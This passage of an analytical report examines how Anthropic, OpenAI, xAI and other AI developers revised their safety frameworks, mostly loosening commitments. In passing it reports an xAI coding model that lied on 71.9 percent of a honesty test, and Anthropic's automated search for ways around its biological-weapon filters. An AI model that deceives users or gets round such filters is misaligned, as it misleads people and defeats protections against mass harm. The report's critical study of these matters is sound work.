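Some companies fail before they can reform. DigiNotar, a Dutch firm, issued the certificates that let browsers confirm a website's identity. Hackers broke into its systems in the summer of 2011 and issued hundreds of false certificates. Browser makers stopped trusting its certificates, and the firm was bankrupt by late September. Its customers could easily buy certificates elsewhere, while most Windows users in 2002 had no practical alternative. Microsoft's dominance may have made it much safer for the company to interrupt its work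 than it would be for an AI developer with several close rivals.

The choice of cases also exaggerates the importance of crises. Journalists and regulators write about reforms that follow a scandal, while a company that quietly fixes its security before one leaves few public records. Facebook's 2014 motto is the only reform in the table that tightened anything without a public crisis, and it is known mainly because the motto it replaced was famous. Much of the remaining evidence comes from people with a stake in the outcome. Lipner, for example, considers Microsoft's development process his greatest achievement.

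Microsoft's 2002 case shows that a company of 50,000 people can stop work on its most important product. Three cases are too few to estimate how often such companies manage this or how much it usually costs them. That would require a list of companies chosen without regard to the outcome, which the FTC's data security orders could provide. The agency has issued dozens of these orders since the early 2000s, with dates and broadly similar terms, to companies of very different sizes. Researchers could follow every company on the list, including those that closed or were sold, and compare them with similar companies that never received an order.

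## Anthropic's revisions of its scaling policy

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The largest revision, version 3.0, took about a year of internal effort, while at least one smaller revision took little more than a month. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on 3.0, has explained at length why he wanted it and how hard it was to achieve. His is one of the few insider accounts of what it takes to change a commitment at an AI developer, but he has a stake in how people judge version 3.0.

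### Nine versions

The dates and changes in the table come from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Effective date | Days since previous version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | | First version |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | 392 | More general rules for tests and safeguards; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
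| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | 167 | New threshold for help to state weapons programs; AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | 44 | Sophisticated insiders excluded from ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | 286 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | 37 | Clearer AI research threshold; statement that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | 27 | New powers over external review for the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
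| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | 27 | Revised threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | 43 | AI research threshold revised again; fewer employees see unredacted risk reports |

Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated the policy's web page, on December 2, 2026.

Version 2.0 replaced many specific rules with general ones, partly because Anthropic's practice had already moved away from them. The first version called for a sixfold buffer between the models Anthropic tested and a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic found that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish such a buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence, so it dropped the sixfold figure. It also stopped having its board approve specific tests in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often.

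### What version 3.0 changed

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". If the safeguards were not ready, the company would have to pause, apparently regardless of what its competitors were doing.

The promise had an exception, though, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, traces how it changed. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the broader exception in the second version, if a competitor passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own and would press the US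 government to act. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be unconditional. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Several former commitments are now only recommendations to the industry.

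| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Required if safeguards were inadequate, with an exception for competitors' behavior | Required only in certain competitive situations |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Required |
| Protection of model weights against state attackers | Expected at a later threshold | Recommended for the industry |
| Plans for later safeguards | Broad standards, mostly undefined | Dated public goals in a roadmap, which are not binding |
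| Public account of risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |
| Outside review | Expert input on assessments | Full review of heavily redacted reports on very capable models, or when the Trust asks for one |

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong protections, which it could lower if competitors failed to match them. They say it now starts with weaker ones and will add to them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

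The policy still requires Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match the model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it must delay until it matches their overall standard of protection. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often know too little about other companies to tell whether either situation applies. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor has adopted at similar cost, but it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

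### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do research on the most advanced models. This would justify making the promise depend on what competitors do, which the old policy already did in its footnote. It is a weaker argument for removing the promise from the main text.

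Anthropic also said that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. For biological weapons, it could not show either that the risk was low or that it was high, and by the time longer studies were finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, but ambiguous results made this unlikely.

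Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds, which required further safeguards, within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the model weights against state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting it to similar effect. Staff preparing for those thresholds could either gamble on ambitious projects or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon.

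He thought this was affecting how the company assessed risk. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the later thresholds, its own policy would require it to slow down, which would be very damaging and, as far as he could see, do little for the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not believe that Anthropic made an unreasonable assessment. If he is right about the pressure, a commitment that is hard to change can distort the evidence meant to trigger it.

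### Where the year went

In February 2025, a month after he joined Anthropic full-time, Karnofsky began pushing for the revision that became version 3.0. He had always thought of the original policy as a first attempt and had not expected it to become "very difficult to iterate on". He wishes the revision had been much faster.

He cites the year of effort when people ask what a commitment is worth if the company can revise it at any time. A long and difficult process would support his answer, but outsiders cannot check how the process went because Anthropic has not published drafts or internal dates. His description of pressure on risk assessments is more credible because it reflects badly on his employer, though it also supports the revision he wanted.

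The year is counted from when one adviser began to argue for a change, which may have been well before the company decided to make it. Some of the delay could therefore have come from reasoned disagreement, which can be explained without inertia theory. A colleague who thought the old promise was right had good grounds to oppose the revision.

Karnofsky does not divide the year among its causes, but his account gives some support to four of them.

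**Public expectation** is the best-supported explanation. Karnofsky complains that people treated the policy as a "sacred cow" and saw any loosening as dishonorable. Readers of early drafts of version 3.0 and its accompanying material asked many questions about how particular audiences would interpret it. In 1977, Hannan and Freeman listed this kind of threat to an organization's legitimacy among the external sources of inertia.

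Employees debated whether a public goal would motivate the company as strongly as the possibility of having to stop training. Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked mainly because everyone knew the leadership had publicly endorsed its goals, so anyone who put a goal at risk met resistance. This shared knowledge would also make the goals harder to reconsider.

Anthropic published its first roadmap and risk report with the new policy. For each roadmap goal, the drafters asked who would have to contribute, whether those people thought it was achievable, and when the company might regret promising it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* dates one of the goals to February 19, five days before publication. Karnofsky would have preferred external review to become mandatory at a somewhat lower level of capability, and says the higher threshold is partly due to where the team chose to spend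 its limited time.

Karnofsky does not directly blame Anthropic's size, though it may have lengthened the drafting, because goals that involve many departments require more consultation as a company grows. But Anthropic has explained only one revision by its growth, and in that case growth made the change more likely. Version 3.4 guarantees fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of to everyone with regular clearance, because a larger company has more reason to limit access to its secrets. By the end of September, 200 people were less than 4 percent of the staff.

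A cascade of forced changes probably explains little of the delay. No AI model had triggered a pause, so removing the promise to pause gave no department new work. Hannan and colleagues' model would therefore predict an easy change, but it leaves out moral attachment to existing arrangements, which seems to have mattered a lot. Version 3.0 both loosened a commitment, which required persuasion, and added risk reports and a roadmap, which created new work. Nobody outside the company can tell how long either change would have taken alone.

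### Large and small revisions

Anthropic still made smaller changes while it was preparing version 3.0. It published version 2.1 in March 2025 and version 2.2 in May. After the 3.0 rewrite, it published four more versions in 134 days.

The time between two versions is a poor measure of how long a change took, because work on it may have started before the earlier version came out. The two main clarifications in version 3.1, however, took at most 37 days, because Anthropic made them in response to points readers raised after version 3.0 came out.

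The formal approval procedure cannot explain the difference, because it is the same for a new definition as for a complete rewrite. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose every change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The contrast partly fits the distinction between core and peripheral features. The conditions for halting development are core by Hannan and Freeman's 1984 list, and changing them took a year. Reporting dates are peripheral, and version 3.4 of the policy changed one by allowing a risk report to describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication.

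Version 3.2 fits less well. It changed who has authority over part of the company's safety work by giving the Trust the power to approve external reviewers and to request a review. Authority is on the 1984 list, yet this version came out only 27 days after the previous one. The change was probably peripheral by the later criterion of how much further change a provision forces, since it affected only the Trust, a few executives and the reviewers.

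The AI research threshold is another awkward case, because it determines when Anthropic's most demanding plans apply, and the company revised it twice within five months of the rewrite. Version 3.1 clarified that the threshold means doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, models normally improve ninefold in a year, through three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient. At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one, improving 81-fold (9 × 9). Version 3.4 added that AI does not cross the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown from other causes.

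These revisions changed an important definition without publicly abandoning a promise. The speed of a revision may depend more on whether it does so than on whether the provision is core. That would fit the evidence that public expectation caused much of the delay to 3.0. But 3.0 is the only revision of its scale so far, and a complete rewrite would take longer than a new definition at almost any organization.

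### The dispute over friction

Critics of version 3.0 argue that commitments are meant to be hard to change. A promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, which is also when a company has the strongest motive to decide that the promise was a mistake. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic now has almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. The company promises to make a good argument that a model is safe, but it judges that argument itself.

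Karnofsky replies that it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but that not every change should be hard. He accepts that revisions deserve close scrutiny and wants some friction, though less than he faced. He objects to people who treat loosening a commitment as wrong before asking whether the new version is better.

Suppose a company considers ten revisions, of which seven would improve its policy and three would weaken it for commercial reasons. If public suspicion delays each revision by a year, the public loses a year of benefit from each of the seven good revisions and avoids a year of harm from each of the three bad ones. The delay is worthwhile if a bad revision does more than 7/3, or about 2.3, times as much harm in a year as a good one does good. People who think a bad revision could contribute to a catastrophe will readily believe that it does, but people who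 think most revisions correct harmful mistakes may not.

A company would have a better option than delaying every revision if an independent reviewer could tell good revisions from bad ones. Anthropic's external reviewers assess its risk reports, but its scaling policy does not require them to assess proposed revisions to the policy itself. Anthropic does not have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect.

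Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but became more favorable after studying it. They think Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway, and that admitting this is better than keeping a promise it would not carry out. They stress that the company did not lower any protection already in place. Still, they think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so would no longer cause the same scandal. They worry that other developers will copy the looser commitments but not the new reports.

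They also argue that Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on its competitors, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Such promises would have been easy to keep, so their absence suggests that the collective action problem does not explain everything the company left out.

Anthropic's reasoning also implies that only regulation can solve the problem, and Williams and Freund think the company has lobbied for it less than that conclusion warrants. One reader who replied to Karnofsky had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments, and was more saddened that Karnofsky seemed to be shirking responsibility for government regulation. Karnofsky says he is disappointed by how little interest governments have shown, but doesn't consider this new. He thinks a company pausing alone would look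 alarmist and help its rivals.

### Goals that are easier to change

The new roadmap is much easier to revise than the old policy. Anthropic promises to try not to make goals less ambitious merely because it cannot meet them, but it can otherwise change them as its priorities change. Mowshowitz suspects that the goals are in a separate document because Anthropic expects to update them often.

The roadmap's log records two such decisions on May 5, 2026. Anthropic moved the target for the first phase of its experimental security projects from May 15 to September 30, because it had decided that a broad set of smaller security improvements would do more good sooner. It also decided not to set a new goal for data retention (how long it keeps records of how people use its models), explaining that a major project on the subject was already under way and did not need a public deadline.

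The change to the security projects addressed a problem Karnofsky had seen under the old policy, when work on a few prominent measures may have drawn people away from duller improvements. Under a binding deadline, staff might have completed the less useful project first. But the company moved the deadline only ten days ahead of time, and outsiders have to trust its explanation. By October 6, nearly three months before the target date, Anthropic had also built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters and compared the system's findings with those of outside participants in its bug bounties.

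The risk reports have made some problems more visible. In the second, published in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary. Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The gap affected protections against chemical and biological weapons, so the company had not fully kept its promise, made under both the old policy and the new one, to maintain them.

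Anthropic invited outside review before its policy required it. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report in response. A reviewer willing to publish such a finding is a better check than a company's assessment of itself, although this review covered only one kind of risk. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust could have requested a review of the August report but had not. METR examined that report's section on automated research anyway, as part of a separate assessment.

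### The threshold of November 2026

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had crossed its AI research threshold by then. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's private figures to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the doubling that the threshold requires. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold.

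Anthropic had revised the definition on July 8, a week before the date that METR examined. Four months later, the company declared the threshold met under the revised definition, even though the timing of the revision could look like an attempt to avoid crossing it. In a November 10 amendment to its prospectus, the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model did not meet the threshold by itself.

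The declaration is an early test of Karnofsky's argument. According to Williams and Freund, the threshold in 3.0 was close to the higher of the two AI research thresholds in the old policy. Karnofsky says that declaring a model over that old threshold would have required Anthropic to slow down or pause, and that the company was under great pressure not to do so. Under the new policy, it made a similar declaration within nine months, just before selling shares to the public. This is some evidence that a company assesses its models more candidly when the consequences for it are milder.

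Critics can cite the same event as the point when the old promise to pause would have mattered. Crossing the threshold no longer obliges Anthropic to pause. The company instead plans to strengthen security, monitor AI development more closely and test its models' behavior more thoroughly, with external review of any heavily redacted report. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic for racing toward AI that can build itself. Even the old policy might not have stopped Anthropic, since the company could have invoked the exception for competitors.

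The revision also came only just in time for Anthropic. Karnofsky had opposed waiting until the last moment, partly because a company that drops a rule just as it is about to apply encourages others to do the same. If the work had taken nine months longer, Anthropic would have had to choose, while preparing to sell shares, between pausing, using the exception and rewriting its policy. The revision took a year, which is not long for a company to reconsider a central promise but was more than half of the 21 months between Karnofsky's first efforts and the declaration.

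Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic can still choose to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to withhold it at signs of trouble. Since version 3.0, Anthropic's policy has relied mostly on the company being willing to do so.

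## How often developers revise their frameworks, and in which direction

Anthropic's policy is the most frequently revised of the twelve safety frameworks, so it may not be typical. In September 2026, Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared successive versions of the frameworks commitment by commitment and found that about three quarters of the changes to existing commitments loosened them. Whether this is evidence that developers can change easily depends on what counts as a change and whether their work changed along with the text.

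### How Zhu counted changes

Seven of the twelve developers had revised their frameworks at least once. Zhu traced twelve of their revisions: four by xAI, two each by Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one each by OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the Korean company Naver.

Zhu studied individual commitments, defined as statements that bind the company to a practice at any strength from "must" to "may". For each one, Zhu looked for a counterpart in the next version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document. Zhu also recorded new commitments, for a total of 710 entries.

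A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how firmly the company was bound, what it would disclose, or what followed from a result. New wording with the same force did not count. Microsoft, for example, once promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but in its 2026 version it promises to do so at least every twelve months, which is a material weakening.

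In the table, "loosened" includes commitments that a company removed or moved elsewhere. The last column gives the share of material changes, including additions, that a reader could not fully identify from the company's own account of the revision.

| Revision | Loosened | Tightened | Added | Not fully identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
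| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account published |

### Mostly downward, with exceptions

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) loosened them. (The rows above add up to 307, a discrepancy too small to matter.) The share stays between 67 and 78 percent when any one developer is left out. Zhu counted a commitment as loosened if it became stricter in one way and laxer in another. Excluding those 54 cases lowers the share to 70 percent.

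Only three of the twelve revisions tightened more commitments than they loosened. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 tightened ten and loosened six. Meta's second version tightened slightly more than it loosened and added 57 commitments. The third, an xAI revision, changed only four existing commitments.

The 75 percent figure is misleading on its own because it leaves out new commitments. If every new commitment counts as tightening, developers tightened or added 250 commitments and loosened 230, which is close to even. That count is too generous, since a new commitment can be as weak as "we may consider". Neither count weights commitments by importance. Meta, for example, added commitments in its new version but also changed the response to a "high" risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

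Twelve revisions is also a very small sample. If each were equally likely to mostly loosen or mostly tighten a framework, nine or more would mostly loosen it about 7 percent of the time.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. A framework that combined the best provision for each criterion from all twelve would have scored 54 percent. Developers have therefore been loosening frameworks that were not very demanding by these standards to begin with.

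xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were at work, and both lost points. In February 2025, xAI committed itself to having outside experts test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had promised that its safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe enough, "will be updated". In the next version, they "may be updated if deemed necessary".

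The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index found that four leading developers had weakened pledges to pause. It relied on seven outside reviewers, one of whom judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers' grades are therefore weaker evidence than the list of changed pledges, which anyone can check.

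### What developers told their readers

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some explanation from the company. For each of the 392 material changes in those eight, Zhu asked whether someone who read only that explanation would learn which commitment had changed, and in which direction:

- For 140 changes (36 percent), a reader would learn both. Meta's changelog, for instance, stated the change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
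- For 134 (34 percent), a reader would learn only roughly what had changed. Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence", without revealing that reviews would become less frequent.
- For 118 (30 percent), a reader would learn nothing. OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep enabling research and government access from outside, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned it.

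The last two groups add up to Zhu's main figure, the 64 percent of changes that were not fully identified. Longer explanations did not help much. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long and fully identified 28 of 86 changes, while OpenAI's was under 2,000 words and fully identified 18 of 42.

Developers did not fully identify the change in 70 percent of the commitments they loosened and 52 percent of those they tightened. They did not mention the change at all for 33 percent of loosened commitments and 30 percent of tightened ones. So they were about as likely to bring up a loosened commitment as a tightened one, but less likely to make the direction of the change clear when they had loosened it.

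Zhu used AI models for the first round of coding and to check the results, then settled disputed cases personally. No other person coded the data independently. The models were versions of Claude, whose maker is one of the companies studied. Their coding matched Zhu's well on which commitments had changed and in which direction, but less well on how fully a company had announced a change, where agreement fell below the usual standard for even tentative conclusions. Re-examining the disputed cases lowered the share of entirely unmentioned changes from 53 to 30 percent, but lowered the broader figure only from 67 to 64 percent. The 75 and 64 percent figures therefore look fairly reliable, while the 30 percent figure depends heavily on what counts as mentioning a change.

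### Versions, age and size

If a developer's age and size made its framework harder to change, older and larger developers would revise theirs less often. The table shows the number of versions from each developer up to September 2026, when Zhu finished collecting them. Sizes are rough figures for the whole company in 2025.

| Developer | Founded | Employees | First framework | Versions | Revisions per year |
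|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Thousands | September 2023 | 9 | 2.7 |
| xAI | 2023 | Thousands | February 2025 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 (Google 1998) | Tens of thousands or more | May 2024 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Meta | 2004 | Tens of thousands or more | February 2025 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Microsoft | 1975 | Tens of thousands or more | February 2025 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Naver | 1999 | Thousands | June 2024 | 2 | 0.5 |
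| OpenAI | 2015 | Thousands | December 2023 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Amazon | 1994 | Tens of thousands or more | February 2025 | 1 | 0 |
| NVIDIA | 1993 | Tens of thousands or more | February 2025 | 1 | 0 |
| G42 | 2018 | Tens of thousands or more | February 2025 | 1 | 0 |
| Cohere | 2019 | Hundreds or fewer | February 2025 | 1 | 0 |
| Magic | 2022 | Hundreds or fewer | July 2024 | 1 | 0 |

The two developers that revise most often are young, which fits the prediction about age. But Magic and Cohere, which are also young and by far the smallest of the twelve, have never published a second version. Anthropic and OpenAI are about the same size, yet Anthropic revises about seven times as often. Age and size probably matter less than how much a company relies on its framework and how closely outsiders read it.

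The number of versions also hides large differences in what they changed. When Anthropic moved from version 2.2 to 3.0, it changed 60 of its 69 existing commitments and added 26, for a total of 86 material changes. The next revision, version 3.1, contained five: it weakened four commitments out of 60 and added one. (Zhu traced this revision separately, so it is not among the twelve.)

Anthropic changed its policy at a rate of 74 commitments a year between versions 1.0 and 2.0, and 110 a year between versions 2.2 and 3.0, when it was a much larger company. These rates use Le Mens and colleagues' measure of speed, the number of features changed in a given time. The five changes in version 3.1 came within 37 days, a rate of 49 a year. These figures show no slowdown as the company grew before version 3.0, and the lower rate afterwards covers only a few weeks.

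Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework took a year of work, roughly ten times as long as version 3.1, but it contained 17 times as many changes, so each change took less time on average. The number of changes is a poor guide to how hard a revision was, though, because much of the debate inside Anthropic seems to have concerned a single promise.

### Revision and the pace of AI

Inertia is relative to the environment, so the pace of revision matters only in comparison with the pace of AI development. OpenAI provides the clearest test because it said in advance when it expected to revise. Its *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, says the company expected to update the document again before any of its models reached "Critical" capability. This is the higher of the framework's thresholds, and it covers abilities that could create unprecedented ways to cause severe harm.

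On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's April 2025 framework was still in force. Eleven days later, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. The revision came later than OpenAI had thought it should, though the company had not promised to meet that timing and had not confirmed that Astra had Critical abilities.

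OpenAI's framework stayed the same between April 2025 and August 2026. If models improve ninefold a year, as in the example Anthropic uses to explain its AI research threshold, they improved roughly eighteenfold in that time. Anthropic's own policy used to call for a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold improvement, which would take less than eight months at that rate. The old rule would therefore have required at least two new assessments over the same period.

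This is some evidence that the text is slow to change, but weak evidence about the company's practices. On September 28, OpenAI set out guidelines for its training runs in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify them. Engineers and managers can evidently adopt a safeguard before putting it in a framework.

Most of the changes loosened commitments, which doesn't refute the inertia thesis either, because a company that is slow to reorganize can still loosen its commitments easily. The added commitments count against the thesis only if the developers carried them out.

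### Clauses about competitors

The same OpenAI revision added a clause that allows the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor doesn't match them. It applies when another developer releases a model that has High or Critical capability by OpenAI's definitions but lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its requirements in that area, subject to three conditions:

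- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

There is a reasonable case for such a clause. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a competitor's model, a strict filter on OpenAI's model may inconvenience biologists without stopping an attacker. OpenAI must also acknowledge when it uses the clause, so outsiders should be able to tell.

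However, the conditions provide less protection than they seem to. Suppose OpenAI scores 80 out of 100 for protection, a second careful developer scores 70 and a careless one scores 20. Once the careless developer releases a dangerous model, OpenAI could drop to 21 and still be more protective than that developer. The second developer could do the same if it has a similar clause. Only the condition on overall risk could prevent this, and that condition gets easier to satisfy as the careless developer's model does more harm, because OpenAI's contribution to the total looks smaller.

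OpenAI also considers competitors in its ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal safety leaders, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it weighs the existing risk from other companies' models, among other factors. The three conditions do not apply to that judgment, so competitors' weak safeguards could influence a release without OpenAI invoking the clause.

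Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework also let the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models, and Anthropic had an exception for competitors' behavior long before version 3.0 of its own framework. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers summarized the pattern as "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, with the similar condition that well-resourced developers in several countries stop at the same time.

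### Competition and profit

The simplest explanation for this loosening is that strict commitments cost money. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard their safety policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued, as Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, that training the most advanced models costs billions of dollars, and that the investors and computing companies funding it will not accept commitments that reduce their returns. Even a developer that cares about safety would then have to act like one that maximizes profit, or lose the resources it needs to stay among the leaders. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

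Competitor clauses fit this explanation well, as does the timing of some revisions. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 included specific capability thresholds. In July, the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills. Stelling and colleagues point out that the final framework, published in August, no longer contained the thresholds.

Commercial motives explain other changes less well. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", which can hardly have saved any money. Governance was the largest category of material change in Zhu's data, and many governance provisions cost little to keep. If companies were trying to hide commercially motivated changes, they should also have disclosed the expensive ones least fully. Yet they failed to fully identify 78 percent of their changes to governance,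 but only 53 percent of their changes to what happens after a bad test result, which is what causes delays. Zhu did not test whether differences between categories could be due to chance.

### Learning from badly set promises

Developers usually say they revise their frameworks to correct mistakes. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attributes the revision to the company's own testing, advice from outside experts and lessons from the field.

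*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by the independent critic AI Lab Watch, called the new version "clearly better" but still "totally inadequate". It credited the new version with a more sensible structure and more attention to models that misbehave inside the company. Zhu classified 30 of the revision's 32 changes to existing commitments as loosening. Both assessments can be right, since a well-organized document with fewer firm promises may describe better safety work than a confused one with more.

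Learning alone does not explain why revisions went mostly in one direction. If the errors in the first frameworks had been random, some promises would have been too strict and others too lax, and corrections would have gone both ways. For learning to produce a 3-to-1 imbalance, the early promises must have been mostly too strict. That is plausible, because companies wrote them quickly, under public scrutiny and before anyone had tried to follow them.

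The loss of precision is harder to explain. A company that learns it chose the wrong number can replace it with a better one, but developers have repeatedly dropped numbers from their thresholds without replacing them. Changing "will" to "may" also corrects little, because it keeps the original promise but makes it optional. xAI did not explain any of its four revisions, so outsiders can't tell what it learned.

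### Decoupling: when text and practice separate

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that decoupling, a gap between an organization's formal rules and its practice, arises because organizations often adopt such rules to satisfy outsiders. If safety frameworks are decoupled from practice, a developer could weaken its framework without becoming less careful, or keep a strict one that it doesn't follow.

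Zhu thinks decoupling fits the record better than structural secrecy, Diane Vaughan's term for what specialists in a divided organization fail to see. Specialization could explain why companies leave changes out of their accounts, but not why they are less clear about loosening than about other changes. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to mislead, since the people who write these accounts may just be keen to describe the new parts. The evidence is limited because it depends on the category of partly announced changes, where the coders agreed least.

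Gallagher, writing for a newsletter of the Midas Project, which tracks companies' AI safety policies, describes more direct signs of a gap:

- In August 2025, xAI set a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied on half or more of the questions in a test called MASK. About a week later, it released a coding model that lied on 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.
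- In February 2026, Google released an upgraded reasoning mode that scored 84.6 percent on a difficult puzzle test, where the model it was supposedly based on had scored 31.1 percent. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. The company first said that the earlier model's evaluations applied, then that it had done additional ones.
- In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with High capability in cybersecurity. Critics said that the framework required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that can also act independently for long periods.

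Both sides in the OpenAI dispute can cite the framework's wording. The framework requires a report on such safeguards if a model has High capability in "any of the Tracked Categories", which include cybersecurity, but the requirement appears in a table row about long-range autonomy.

In its framework of June 2026, xAI replaced the numerical limit on lying with a general judgment about acceptable risk. This appears in Zhu's data as one more loosened commitment, but ten months earlier the company had already released a model that exceeded the limit.

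### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The three explanations predict different things about when commitments change and what happens to the work.

| | Competition and profit | Learning | Decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a developer loosens a commitment | Shortly before it would delay a model, or after a competitor loosens a similar one | After a test or a review shows that the commitment does not work | At times unrelated to changes in the work |
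| What replaces it | Nothing, or more discretion | A better measure or method | Wording that suits outsiders |
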